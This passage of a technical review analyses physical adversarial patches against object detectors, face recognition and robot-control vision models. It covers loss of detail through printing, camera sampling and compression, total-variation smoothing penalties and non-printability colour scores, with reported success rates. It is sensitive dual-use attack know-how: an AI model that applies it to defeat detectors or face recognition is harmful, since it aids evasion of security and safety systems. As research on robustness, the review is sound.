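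Coloured light also weakened the printed patch. Under one coloured lamp, mAP was 0.4 with the printed patch, compared with 0.14 in a digital version of the scene, which a small neural network had recoloured to match as closely as it could. The printed patch failed under lamp colours from blue to violet, whereas the digital one was only slightly affected, and at different hues. Recolouring an image in software is evidently a poor substitute for changing the lamp, although these results come from one scene and one patch.

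### Lens blur

A lens spreads each point of light over a small spot, and poor focus or movement makes the spot larger. This removes fine detail and mixes the colours of neighbouring texels. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2019), in *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources*, use a model that combines such blur with the printer's. They were studying passport photographs that blend two people's faces, which are hard to detect after printing and scanning because the process removes most of the fine traces of editing. Without the details of its noise terms, the model is

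$$\tilde I=K\big[I*\tau_P*\tau_S+\text{noise}\big]\cdot s$$

where $I$ is the original image, $\tau_P$ and $\tau_S$ are the blur of the printer and the scanner, $*$ means applying a blur, $K$ is the device's response to brightness and colour, and $s$ is the sampling into pixels.

The settings were chosen to make simulated scans look like real ones, and each blur was a filter three pixels wide with a standard deviation of 1.2 pixels. Two such filters in sequence leave about 3% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 2 pixels, 17% at 4 pixels, 69% at 8 and 91% at 16. In the example shown, the frequency spectrum of a real scan had a correlation of 0.77 with the original file's spectrum and 0.93 with the simulated scan's. Those were professional prints on high-quality photographic paper, and a scanner works at a fixed distance with its own lamp, so a camera some distance from a patch will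 usually lose more detail.

### Sensor sampling and the finest stripe that survives

However sharp the print and the lens, a camera can't record detail much smaller than one of its pixels. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many texels fall within one pixel of an aerial image:

$$\rho=\frac{R\,g}{s}$$

If a patch has $R$ texels along a side $s$ metres long, and each image pixel covers $g$ metres, then each pixel spans $\rho = Rg/s$ texels along that side. For a 2.0 m square patch with 256 texels per side, at 0.056 m per pixel, $\rho$ is 256 × 0.056 / 2.0, or 7.17 texels per pixel, and the whole patch is only about 36 pixels wide.

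A stripe pattern needs at least two pixels per period, one for the dark stripe and one for the light. The finest period the camera can record is therefore about 14 texels, or 11 cm on the vehicle's roof. The file can hold 128 cycles across the patch and the photograph about 18, so the photograph keeps roughly one in 51 of the file's two-dimensional frequency components. The model receives about 36 × 36 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,888 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the file. An attack may still work, since Guo and colleagues' whole-image attack succeeded under a similar limit. But the photograph loses any attack strength that the optimiser has put into finer detail.

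In a checkerboard of single black and white texels, one image pixel covers a block of roughly 7 × 7 texels, which contains 25 white texels and 24 black ones, or the reverse. With white as 1 and black as 0, the pixel's average is 25/49 = 0.51 or 24/49 = 0.49, so the camera records an almost uniform grey square. A checkerboard with squares 16 texels wide would still be visible, because each square covers more than two pixels in each direction.

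When fine black and white detail blurs into grey, that grey may be different from the grey computed during optimisation. A camera sensor averages light, whereas resizing software usually averages pixel values. In the common sRGB format, a pixel value of 0.5 represents about 21% of full brightness. Software that averages pixel values would turn an area that is half black and half white into 0.5. The same area in print reflects half the light, which a camera would record as about 0.74, before any effect of ink and paper.

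Detail finer than the limit can also appear in the image as a false pattern, called moiré. If each pixel averages the light evenly over its own square, stripes that repeat every 8 texels appear as stripes that repeat about every 10 pixels, with 11% of the original contrast. These broad stripes are not in the optimised patch, and they change with the camera's position.

Colour detail disappears sooner than brightness detail in many cameras. Sharma and Trussell describe a common, economical sensor design in which each pixel records only one colour, with green, red and blue pixels in the ratio 2:1:1, and software fills in the missing values. Red pixels are two apart in each direction, as are blue pixels. Unless the software can infer the missing detail from the green pixels, a red or blue stripe pattern needs a period of about four pixels to be recorded, which would be 29 texels on the roof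 patch.

The sampling limit gets coarser with distance. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated camera, the finest period that can be recorded grows from about 7 texels at a height of 20 m to about 22 at 60 m. In views from almost directly overhead, the success rate of one of their printable patches against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 fell from 69% at 19–30 m to 3.6% at 50–63 m. They consider this consistent with the sampling limit, but the limit can't explain all of it. They had already blurred the patch to suit 0.056 m per pixel, which corresponds to a height of about 40 m. Success had fallen to 18% at 30–40 m, even though the camera could still record nearly all of the patch's detail at that height. The vehicle and the patch also cover fewer pixels from higher up, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the loss of detail.

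### Processing, compression and resizing

Before saving a picture, a camera usually adjusts its exposure and white balance, which changes the patch's colours. It usually also reduces noise and sharpens edges. Noise reduction can remove fine texture from the patch because the software can't reliably distinguish the patch's speckle from sensor noise. Sharpening strengthens edges but can't restore stripes that the sensor never recorded. These settings differ between cameras, and Woo and Lee cite earlier research in which the differences strongly affected how stable an attack was.

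JPEG compression removes mostly fine detail. It uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of striped and checkered patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step set for that pattern. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the step is 11 or 12 for the broadest stripes and 99 for the finest checkerboard. Weak fine patterns therefore round to zero, while equally weak broad ones survive. Many cameras also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which blurs fine colour contrast.

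The last step is often to shrink the photograph to the size the model accepts. Bagley and colleagues point out that this has much the same effect as viewing the patch from further away, since both mix neighbouring colours and smooth out high-frequency patterns. Shrinking can remove more detail than the camera does, and a better camera doesn't help an attacker if the model's input size limits the detail. For example, if a system shrinks a frame from 1,280 pixels wide to the 416 used by the YOLOv2 detector of Thys and colleagues, a patch 36 pixels wide becomes about 12 pixels wide. The finest period it can show rises from 14 texels to 44, and fewer than six cycles fit across the patch.

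### How large the errors are

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, give an early measurement of the printing error. When they printed a perturbation and scanned it back in, the pixel values were off by 22.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 38.22. That average is 13 times the change needed in their digital tests, where a perturbation spread over a whole face made a face-recognition model fail every time by changing each pixel by only 1.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.93.

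That comparison rules out printing the faint whole-face perturbation, but it is less of a problem for patches. If the figures use the usual scale from 0 to 255, as they appear to, a mean error of 22.9 is about 9% of the difference between black and white, and a patch can use that whole range. The bigger problem may be how uneven the error is. Its standard deviation is well above its mean, so many pixels must be nearly right and some far off. The average also combines colour errors with blur and leaves out any error that distance and room lighting would add.

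Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how printing and photographing affect a patch attack. They optimised patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They attacked YOLOv3 with DPatch and Faster R-CNN with a variant, Robust DPatch, using the default settings of a public software library. Neither method, as implemented there, penalises roughness or unprintable colours. They printed the patches on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and photographed them from half a metre away. The table gives the detectors' average confidence in the objects.

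| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Same patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Mean of both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The digital patches lowered confidence by 0.31 on average and the printed ones by 0.07, so less than a quarter of the effect remained. For YOLOv3, nearly all of the remaining effect came from the cup, where confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.24 with the digital patch and 0.58 with the printed one. For the other four objects, average confidence was no lower with a printed patch than without a patch.

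The digital attack was fairly weak. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the digital patches hid the object in two of the ten object-and-detector pairs, and the printed patches hid it in none. A stronger attack might still have worked after printing, but the camera was close and the printer excellent, so most real attackers would face worse conditions. Noise in the pattern is unlikely to be the only reason the patches lost their effect, because in another example a patch designed to look natural lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence in a cup from 1.0 to 0.4 digitally and had no effect once printed.

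Biton and colleagues, who went on to optimise patches with a projector instead, blame the printed colours and the noise of real scenes. On colour, they report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and their printed versions. This is weak evidence, because a pixel counts as different even if it is off by a single brightness level. When they photographed an unchanged scene repeatedly, 30 seconds apart under constant conditions, 78.26% of pixels differed between shots.

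The largest difference at any pixel averaged 221 out of a possible 255 between the digital and printed patches, compared with 75 between shots of the unchanged scene. Printing and photographing a patch therefore changes some pixels far more than ordinary camera noise does. Wrong colours may not be the only cause, because the difference is just as large if blur or a slight misalignment puts a black texel where the file has a white one.

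Colour and camera effects also weaken patches aimed at other kinds of model. *TRAP*, the attack on models that control robots, reports that a patch optimised only digitally generally stops working once printing, the camera and the lighting distort it.

Schack and colleagues tried to separate the effects of losing detail and losing colour by degrading images in software. When they heavily blurred the whole scene, the patch had no effect on the detector, and its effect returned only as they restored detail. Reducing the number of colours in the image left the patch about as effective as before. They attributed this to the patch's varied colours, many of which remained in the reduced palette. However, wrong colours are a worse problem than fewer colours, and the same patch had failed under a blue or violet lamp even though its shapes were intact.

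## How does a smoothness penalty work, and how strong should it be?

Printers and cameras lose fine detail, so an attacker can discourage it by adding a loss term that grows with the differences between neighbouring texels. The usual term is total variation (TV). Sharif and colleagues used it for adversarial eyeglass frames, and Bagley and colleagues say it is now broadly used in physical attacks.

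### The formula and the three-part loss

Sharif and colleagues define total variation as

$$TV(p)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{v_{i,j}^2+h_{i,j}^2},\qquad v_{i,j}=p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j},\quad h_{i,j}=p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j}$$

where $p_{i,j}$ is the value of the texel in row $i$ and column $j$. For each texel, $v$ is the difference from the texel below and $h$ is the difference from the texel to the right. The formula combines the two like the short sides of a right-angled triangle and adds up the results over the whole patch. For a colour patch, the simplest approach is to do this for red, green and blue separately and add the three totals.

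Sharif and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. First, natural images consist of areas where colours change gradually, so smooth frames look more ordinary and the wearer can more plausibly deny an attack. Second, because of sampling noise, a camera is unlikely to record extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately. They did not argue that smoothness would make the attack more effective in the image file.

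They multiplied TV by 0.15 before adding it to the loss, and said they hadn't tried many weights because each attack took so much computation. Each of their three wearers avoided recognition in at least 80% of the photographs, though one needed larger frames against one of the two models. The loss also included a colour penalty, and they optimised the frames over many photographs of each wearer, so these results don't show how much the smoothing contributed.

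Thys and colleagues turned this into the loss that many later attacks on detectors copied:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{nps}}+\beta L_{\text{tv}}+L_{\text{obj}}$$

$L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the image, $L_{\text{tv}}$ is total variation, and $L_{\text{nps}}$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were chosen by trial. The optimiser lowers the total, so it keeps a rough detail only if that detail lowers the objectness by more than it adds to the penalties. Woo and Lee use the same three terms. Bagley and colleagues show their patches on a screen, so they omit only the colour term.

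### What total variation charges for

For a grey patch of 4 × 4 texels, with black as 0 and white as 1, the table compares total variation with a simpler penalty that adds up the squared differences between neighbouring texels.

| Pattern | Total variation | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single texels | 18.7 | 24 |
| Left half black, right half white | 4 | 4 |
| Even ramp from black to white | 4 | 1.3 |
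| Uniform grey | 0 | 0 |

In the checkerboard, nine texels have a neighbour both below and to the right, and each contributes $\sqrt{2}$. Six more, along the right and bottom edges, have only one such neighbour and contribute 1 each. The bottom-right texel contributes nothing, so the total is $9\sqrt{2}+6\approx18.7$. In the half-and-half patch, each of the four rows has one jump from 0 to 1. In the ramp, each row runs 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, and its three steps also add up to 1.

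The half-and-half patch and the ramp have the same total variation because the steps in a row that only gets brighter always add up to the total change, whatever their sizes. Penalizing total variation therefore removes speckle without preferring a ramp to a sharp edge. A penalty on the squared steps spreads sharp edges into ramps, because one step of 1 adds 1 to the penalty while three steps of 1/3 add only 1/3 in total.

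Some attacks drop the square root and add the absolute vertical and horizontal differences. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), an attack on traffic signs, uses this version and cites better edge preservation as an advantage over squared differences. The three patterns then score 24, 4 and 4, so an edge and a ramp still score the same. The main difference is that diagonal edges score up to 41% higher than horizontal or vertical ones of the same length.

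For shapes of a single colour, total variation is roughly the length of the outline multiplied by the contrast across it. One white texel on a black background has a total variation of 3.4. Sixteen scattered white texels have a total of 54.6, but only 15.4 if they form a 4 × 4 block. The penalty is therefore lower for large, compact shapes than for scattered ones with the same amount of black and white.

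The formula above penalises a ramp as much as a hard border. Bagley and colleagues use the same formula, but they write that TV "only produces smoothed gradients of color" and present their own method, which groups texels into flat regions with hard borders, as an improvement on it. If patches made with TV do have soft transitions, the cause is probably something else, such as the random rescaling during optimisation, which spreads each image pixel's gradient over several neighbouring texels.

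### How the penalty changes each step

In a single row of texels, if one texel is brighter than both its neighbours, darkening it slightly lowers the total variation by twice the change. If its value lies between theirs, a small change has no effect on the total. The penalty therefore pushes against speckle but leaves ramps and edges alone. The push is equally strong however faint the speckle is, so weak speckle disappears completely and leaves flat colour. Under a squared penalty, the push weakens as the difference between neighbouring texels shrinks.

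The attack gradient has to overcome this push. On a plain background, an isolated texel adds 3.4 to the total variation per unit of contrast, so it survives only if it lowers the attack loss by more than 3.4 times the penalty weight per unit of contrast. A 4 × 4 block adds 15.4, or slightly less than 1 per texel, so the reduction required from each texel is less than a third as large. For larger blocks, the required reduction per texel is roughly four times the weight divided by the block's width. If every texel lowers the attack loss equally, doubling the weight therefore doubles the minimum width at which a shape survives.

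The weight therefore roughly sets the minimum size of useful detail, though this minimum varies across the patch. A small feature can stay if it helps the attack enough, whereas blurring the whole patch would weaken that feature no matter how much it helped.

Too high a weight also removes the large shapes, because the penalty counts every edge in proportion to its contrast and is zero only for a uniform patch.

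### Why the weights in different papers don't compare

Published weights differ widely. Sharif and colleagues used 0.15, and Woo and Lee use 2.5 by default, a value that Bagley and colleagues also use and credit to Thys and colleagues. *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on pedestrian detectors, uses 0.1. Readers can infer little from these weights about which patches are smoother.

One reason is that some formulas add up the differences over the patch and others average them. The version in *The Outline of Deception* divides by the number of pixels, which for a patch of 256 × 256 texels makes the penalty 65,536 times smaller at the same weight. The attack terms also differ in scale. A single objectness score can't exceed 1, whereas Sharif and colleagues added up a loss over all their training photographs, and *AdvSerial* multiplies its detection loss by 0.5. Resolution matters as well, because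 redrawing a design of flat shapes with twice as many texels along each side doubles the summed penalty and halves the averaged one.

The formula printed in a paper may not show whether its program summed or averaged the differences between neighbouring texels. Woo and Lee give the penalty only as TV and apply it to strips of 400 × 25 texels. If their program summed the differences, a single black-and-white edge across the narrow side would add 25 to the loss at a weight of 1.0. No reduction in objectness could offset that, so the optimiser would produce a flat strip. But they describe patches full of varied colours at low weights, so their program presumably averages over the texels. Anyone who copied their weight into a summed penalty would get a far smoother patch.

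### Woo and Lee's sweep

Woo and Lee tested seven weights for the smoothness penalty on the strips laid around a car, with YOLOv3 as the detector. They kept the colour penalty's weight fixed. During optimisation they varied the patch's size, rotation, brightness and contrast and added simulated weather. The table shows how much each patch lowered the detector's objectness scores on ordinary test images and images with simulated rain, fog, snow and other changes.

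| TV weight | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness reduction, ordinary images | 33.18% | 80.79% | 79.37% | 76.23% | 72.54% | 53.52% | 47.19% |
| Objectness reduction, with weather | 36.76% | 71.32% | 71.80% | 69.17% | 66.72% | 56.26% | 53.23% |

Moderate smoothing more than doubled the effect on ordinary images. The weight mattered little between 1.0 and 5.5, since raising it across that range reduced the effect by only about 8 percentage points. Weights of 1.0 and 2.5 switch order when weather is added, so the difference between them is probably too small to matter. Nearly all the gain came between 0 and 1.0, and the sweep doesn't show how small a weight would have been enough.

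The most surprising results are at the two ends of the table. Random strips of the same size, which Woo and Lee used as a control, lowered objectness by 20.65% on ordinary images. The optimised strips without smoothing lowered it by only 12.5 points more. At a smoothing weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour, yet they lowered objectness by 14 points more than the unsmoothed ones.

Woo and Lee attribute the decline at high weights to the loss of high-frequency patterns that the attack needs. That may be partly right, but the unsmoothed patch could contain any high-frequency pattern and did worst. They also describe moderate smoothing as a balance between printability and attack strength. But nobody printed the patches in this sweep, so better printing can't explain the gain.

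### Why smoothing might help inside the image file

Fine detail can still weaken a patch in a digital test. Woo and Lee paste the patch at a random scale, then shrink the whole image to 256 × 256 pixels before passing it to the detector. The simulated rain and fog in their weather tests also blur the image. Shrinking can average noise into a dull colour, as happens when the camera is far away, while broad areas of strong colour survive. This could explain why an almost uniform strip beat a noisy one.

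The optimiser trains through the same resizing, though, so it should adapt, but how well it can depends on the software. Some resizing methods compute each pixel from a few texels and skip the rest. The skipped texels receive no gradient in that step and keep their random starting values, and the next random scale may use them. Total variation would then help by pulling skipped texels towards the neighbours that the attack has just updated, so that the detector would receive much the same pattern whichever texels the resizing used.

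Unfinished optimisation is another possible cause. Shrestha and colleagues compared several levels of constraint after 400 steps, and the attack was strongest at the level that combined a blur with a smoothness penalty. After 3,000 steps, that peak had disappeared. They attributed the peak to too little training, because the unconstrained patch has so many free values to set. Their result doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the blur, but it shows that smoothing can look helpful just because it speeds up the search. Training Woo and Lee's patch with a penalty weight of 0 for much longer would test this directly.

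Smoothing may also keep the patch from fitting its training images too closely. *SwitchPatch* (2025) uses its TV term for a related reason, to keep the patch from overfitting to the digital setting. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, an unconstrained patch trained for 1,000 steps removed 3.3% of the vehicle pixels it did not cover in its training images and 2.2% in images of other vehicles, a drop of about a third. Woo and Lee's unsmoothed patch had less than half the effect of their best one, so overfitting on that scale wouldn't account for the whole difference, although the models and tasks differ.

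Experiments on face recognition found the opposite effect. In *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022) optimised eyeglass patterns with and without a total variation penalty, and the penalty lowered the success rate of their digital white-box attacks. They optimised each pattern for a single photograph, over at least 2,000 steps. Because the pattern didn't have to work on other faces or at many sizes, the penalty mostly just restricted the attack.

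Bagley and colleagues built patches from superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring texels with the same colour, and found almost no difference in digital tests between penalty weights of 0 and 2.5. The grouping already removes most isolated speckle, so the penalty has less to remove. All these results fit the view that total variation helps in digital tests by making the search easier or the pattern less sensitive to resizing. They are not evidence that smoothness itself makes a pattern stronger.

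### A sweep with printed patches

*CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the penalty with printed patterns. Its method, Contextual Background Attack, hides aircraft from detectors in aerial images by placing them on a printed background, which leaves the aircraft uncovered. The loss adds total variation to the average objectness of the detected objects.

To compare penalty strengths, the researchers attacked the detector SSD with smoothness weights of 0, 0.15, 1.5, 15 and 150. They printed the patches on a colour laser printer and photographed 18 model aircraft (1:400 scale) on the prints. The attack was weaker at both ends of the range. With little or no smoothing the patch stayed rough, and they thought it could lose much of its strength when printed and photographed. With too much smoothing the pattern became too simple. They chose a weight of 1.5 for their main tests, in which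 SSD found none of the 18 aircraft. Without a patch, it had detected them with an average confidence of 0.996.

The sweep therefore resembles Woo and Lee's, with the best results at intermediate weights. The nonzero weights increased by factors of ten, so the best value could be well above or below 1.5.

It's harder to say why the unsmoothed patch did badly. Lian and colleagues blame printing and photographing, which is plausible because those steps remove a lot of fine detail. But Woo and Lee's unsmoothed patch was already weak before it was printed, and the same could be true here. Separating the two causes would require testing each patch both digitally and on paper. If the unsmoothed patch were strong digitally but weak on paper, printing and photographing would be the cause.

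A smoothness weight chosen for a small print close to the camera may also be too high or too low for a large print far away. At 1:400 scale, a 60 m airliner becomes a 15 cm model. If the background were about that wide and had 256 texels along each side, each texel would be roughly 0.6 mm across. A poster on a car roof has much larger texels, but the camera is much further away.

### Delaying the penalty or relaxing it at edges

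Singh and colleagues thought plain total variation too strict, because it restricts every texel from the first step. They also argued that it rules out a small smooth area whose colour differs strongly from its surroundings. The formula doesn't forbid such an area, but the area has to earn the cost of its outline. Their alternative applies only to texels that have moved far enough from a reference value:

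$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{M_{i,j}M_{i+1,j}\,(d_{i+1,j}-d_{i,j})^2+M_{i,j}M_{i,j+1}\,(d_{i,j+1}-d_{i,j})^2}$$

Here $d_{i,j}$ is a texel's distance from its reference value, and $M_{i,j}$ is 1 once that distance reaches a threshold and 0 before then. Early in the optimisation most texels are below the threshold, so the attack can find a promising pattern before the smoothing begins.

The penalty counts a difference only when both texels have passed the threshold, so it can miss sharp changes. Suppose the reference is black and the threshold is 0.5. In the 4 × 4 checkerboard, the white texels have passed the threshold, but the black ones still match the reference. Every adjacent pair includes a black texel, so the penalty for the whole pattern is zero. The penalty therefore depends on the choice of reference value.

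Singh and colleagues' penalty smoothed the patterns almost as much as the ordinary total variation penalty. The average total variation was 39.3 without a penalty, 19.4 with the ordinary one and 20.9 with theirs. In digital white-box tests, patches made with their penalty had nearly the same success rate as patches made without one. Against models not used in the optimisation, they succeeded 1.8 times as often as patches made without a penalty and 2.9 times as often as those made with the ordinary one. By those figures, the digital attack transferred less well with the ordinary penalty than with none.

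They then printed the patterns as part of face photographs, because some systems register users from printed pictures. They photographed the prints under two brightness levels and two colours of white light while moving the camera through an arc. Without smoothing, an average of 30% of the attacks that had worked digitally still worked on paper, compared with 36% with ordinary total variation and 39% with the thresholded version. Halving the total variation helped the patterns survive printing, but only slightly. They printed only ten examples for each combination of methods, and for one of the four attack algorithms the ordinary penalty did better than the thresholded one.

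Shrestha and colleagues wanted their patches to keep the look of an existing vehicle decal. Ordinary total variation would remove the decal's own outlines along with the noise, so they reduced the penalty wherever the decal has an edge:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}}=\mathbb{E}_u\big[\|\nabla p(u)\|\,e^{-\|\nabla a(u)\|/0.1}\big]$$

The average runs over all positions $u$ in the patch, $\nabla p$ is the difference between neighbouring texels in the patch, and $\nabla a$ is the same difference in the decal. Where the decal is flat, the exponential equals 1 and the full penalty applies. Where the decal has a step of 0.1, the penalty falls to 37%, and at a step of 0.5 it falls to less than 1%. The optimiser can therefore keep strong contrast along the decal's outlines with almost no penalty, while the areas between them become flat.

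This penalty has a weight of 0.05. Its own effect on the attack is hard to judge because it is used alongside a blur, a limited set of colours and a term that keeps the patch close to the decal. The approach also ties the patch to edges chosen for their appearance, which may not be the edges that help the attack most.

Other attacks try to prevent too much smoothing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) combines a smoothness term with one that keeps the variance of the patch's values above a minimum. This guards against the nearly uniform patches that Woo and Lee got at a weight of 40. The variance term doesn't determine the layout, because a checkerboard and a patch that is half black and half white both have a variance of 0.25. The smoothness term still penalizes the checkerboard more.

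*The Outline of Deception* changes the strength of its appearance constraints during training, favouring attack strength first and then a balance between attack and appearance. It argues that overly strong constraints at the start make the attack hard to optimise, and that overly weak ones later leave the patch conspicuous. In short runs by Shrestha and colleagues, constraints helped most when the optimisation had only just begun, which suggests the opposite order. The better order may depend on how many images and sizes the patch has to handle.

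### Patches on a phone screen

Smoothing might be unnecessary for a patch shown on a screen, since it needs no ink or paper. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) made this argument in *From Pixels to Reality* for DiPA, an attack on face recognition in which the attacker holds a phone showing the patch near their mouth. They optimised each patch against three face-recognition models and tested it on other systems, including a commercial camera. They dropped the total variation penalty from the main version to give the pattern more freedom, but also tested a version that kept it.

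The version with total variation did better on all three systems. It stopped the commercial camera from recognising the user in 56% of trials, compared with 48% without the penalty. The other two face-recognition systems were tested by measuring the similarity between photographs with and without the patch, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The scores were 0.755 with the penalty and 0.777 without it on one system, and 0.15 and 0.17 on the other.

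These differences are small. Five volunteers each tried five patches five times, giving 125 trials for each version, so the gap on the camera is ten trials. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the results don't show that dropping the penalty helps.

A screen also removes only some of the reasons for smoothing. Sharif and colleagues' second reason was the camera, which still has to photograph the phone through a lens and record it with a limited number of pixels. DiPA has some protection against speckle even without total variation, because Leonenkova and colleagues optimise the patch at high resolution and shrink it with median pooling before the models receive it. Median pooling replaces each block of texels with its middle value, so the attack gains little from a few extreme texels. However, the pooling only changes what the models receive during optimisation. The phone displays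 the full-resolution patch, so any speckle left in it still reaches the camera.

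## How can a patch be kept to colours a printer can reproduce?

Attackers can steer the optimisation towards colours their printer can produce, or adjust the colours in the finished file so that the right ones come out on paper. Sharif and colleagues did both for their eyeglass frames in 2016, and most later methods build on one or the other. A smoothness penalty doesn't control colour, because a flat patch of one vivid colour has a total variation of zero even if the printer can't reproduce that colour.

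### The non-printability score

Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the RGB colour space at even spacing, then photographed it to see which colours the printer could produce. The photograph contained at least 10,000 different colours. Comparing every texel with all of them at every step would have taken too long, so they reduced the list to 30 representative colours. Their non-printability score (NPS) multiplies a texel's distances to all 30:

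$$\text{NPS}(p)=\prod_{c\in P}|p-c|$$

Here $p$ is the texel's colour, $P$ is the list of printable colours, and $|p-c|$ is the distance between two colours, with their red, green and blue values from 0 to 1 as coordinates. If the texel exactly matches any listed colour, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. The patch's score is the sum of these products over its texels. Sharif and colleagues added this score to the loss with a weight of 0.25.

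Multiplying 30 distances causes a numerical problem. Suppose a texel lies 0.6 from every colour on the list, so that nothing printable is near it. Its score should be high, but it is

$$0.6^{30}\approx 2.2\times10^{-7}$$

or about 2 in 10 million. The gradient is tiny too. Changing one of the distances changes the score at a rate equal to the product of the other 29, which is about $3.7\times10^{-7}$. Even if all 30 colours lay in the same direction from the texel, their combined pull would be only about $1.1\times10^{-5}$, before multiplying by the weight of 0.25. In the same loss, the smoothness penalty pushes an isolated texel towards its neighbours roughly 180,000 times as hard.

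The product also ranks some colours in the wrong order, because it depends mostly on how far a texel is from the list of printable colours as a whole. A texel that is 0.3 from one printable colour and 1.0 from the other 29 scores 0.3. That is more than a million times the score of the texel in the first example, although the second texel is twice as close to its nearest printable colour.

The product can still strongly penalise the most extreme colours, which an unconstrained optimiser tends to produce, but it has almost no effect on moderately unprintable ones. The largest possible distance is about 1.73, between opposite corners of the RGB cube, and a very vivid colour can be more than 1 away from most of the list. If all 30 distances were 1.1, the score would be about 17.

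Thys and colleagues used a simpler form that counts only the nearest printable colour:

$$L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{p}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

The sum runs over the patch's texels, and $C$ is again the list of printable colours. A texel 0.6 from every listed colour now scores 0.6, and moving it 0.01 towards one of them lowers the score by 0.01. The score's gradient has the same size at any distance, so a texel that the attack gradient barely affects will settle on a listed colour.

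*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, squares the distance, which weakens the pull as the texel approaches the printable colour. Both the survey and Thys and colleagues credit the score to Sharif and colleagues, whose own formula was the product. The product is still used, for example in *Ti-Patch* (2024), an attack on models that rate video quality. Papers that report an NPS may therefore have computed quite different quantities.

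*Ti-Patch* also tests a much stricter palette, black and white only, on the reasoning that printers distort those two colours less than others.

### Correcting the colours sent to the printer

An attacker with a list of printable colours still needs to know which RGB values to send to the printer to get them. Suppose the palette file contains a vivid green with RGB values (0.1, 0.8, 0.2), and the printed square appears in the photograph as (0.25, 0.6, 0.3). The duller green goes on the list, and the optimiser may use it in the patch. But if the attacker then sends the duller green to the printer, it will probably come out even duller.

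Sharif and colleagues therefore recorded a map $m$ from each requested colour to the colour that actually appeared. Before printing, they replaced each colour $p$ in the finished pattern with

$$\tilde p=\arg\min_{q}\,|p-m(q)|$$

which is the request whose printed result comes closest to $p$. In the example, they would send the vivid green in order to get the dull one. They compare this to doing a print shop's colour management by hand, and it worked with a household inkjet on glossy paper at about $0.22 per pair of frames.

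The correction can only produce colours the printer can make. If the optimised pattern contains a green outside the printer's gamut, the correction substitutes the closest printable colour, which may be far off. The penalty is meant to keep such colours out of the pattern. Sharif and colleagues used both in their printed tests, so their success rates don't show how much each contributed.

### Learning the colour change with a small network

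Later attacks replace the recorded map with a small neural network that predicts how a colour will look after printing and photographing. The network can estimate colours that were not on the printed chart. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) trains one with 100 hidden units on pairs of requested and photographed colours.

To check it, the same work compares adversarial sticker files with photographs of their prints. The mean squared difference between file and photograph was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12% of the range from black to full brightness. After the network recoloured the file, it was closer to the photograph.

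*TRAP* uses an even smaller network for its patches against robot-control models. The network takes a colour's red, green and blue values, passes them through two layers of 16 units, and returns three new values. It has 387 adjustable parameters. The attacker prints a colour board, photographs it where the patch will be used, and trains the network to convert the colours in the digital file to those in the photograph.

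Sharif and colleagues applied their correction once, after the optimisation had finished. *TRAP* applies its network at every step, before warping the patch into the scene, so the robot's model always receives the predicted printed colours. If the patch contains a green the printer can't make, the network replaces it with the duller green it predicts the printer would produce. The extra vividness therefore doesn't help the attack, and the optimiser can search for a pattern that works without it.

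The network treats each texel separately, so it can't reproduce lens blur or ink spreading into a neighbouring texel. It also learns only one combination of printer, paper, lamp and camera.

*TRAP* supports the calibration with a visual comparison of a photograph of the printed patch and two simulated images, one with calibration and one without. The calibrated image looks more like the photograph. *TRAP* describes the calibration as critical for the attack in the real world, but does not compare success rates with and without it.

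### What the non-printability score leaves out

The score's usefulness depends on its list of colours. Thys and colleagues describe theirs as the colours of "a common printer", and *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) refers only to a list of printable colours. A patch can therefore have a perfect score against a generic list and still contain colours that the attacker's printer can't reproduce.

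Measuring a list of printable colours for the right printer solves only part of the problem. The photograph also depends on the lighting and the camera, so a palette measured in one room may be wrong in another. Schack and colleagues note that their printed patch looked less saturated in photographs than in the file, and that its appearance depended heavily on the camera and the surroundings.

A short list also penalises colours that the printer can reproduce. A gamut is a continuous range of colours, but 30 colours spread evenly over the RGB cube would be about 0.3 apart. A printable colour halfway between two of them is penalised for being 0.15 from each, as an unprintable colour at the same distance would be. The penalty therefore pulls the patch towards the listed colours, not just into the gamut.

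RGB distance is another weak point, since two pairs of colours can be equally far apart in RGB while one pair looks much more different to a person. The perceptual measure ΔE00 corrects for this, so it describes print quality better. It may not predict attack strength any better, though, because the attacked model receives RGB values and may respond to a difference that people barely notice.

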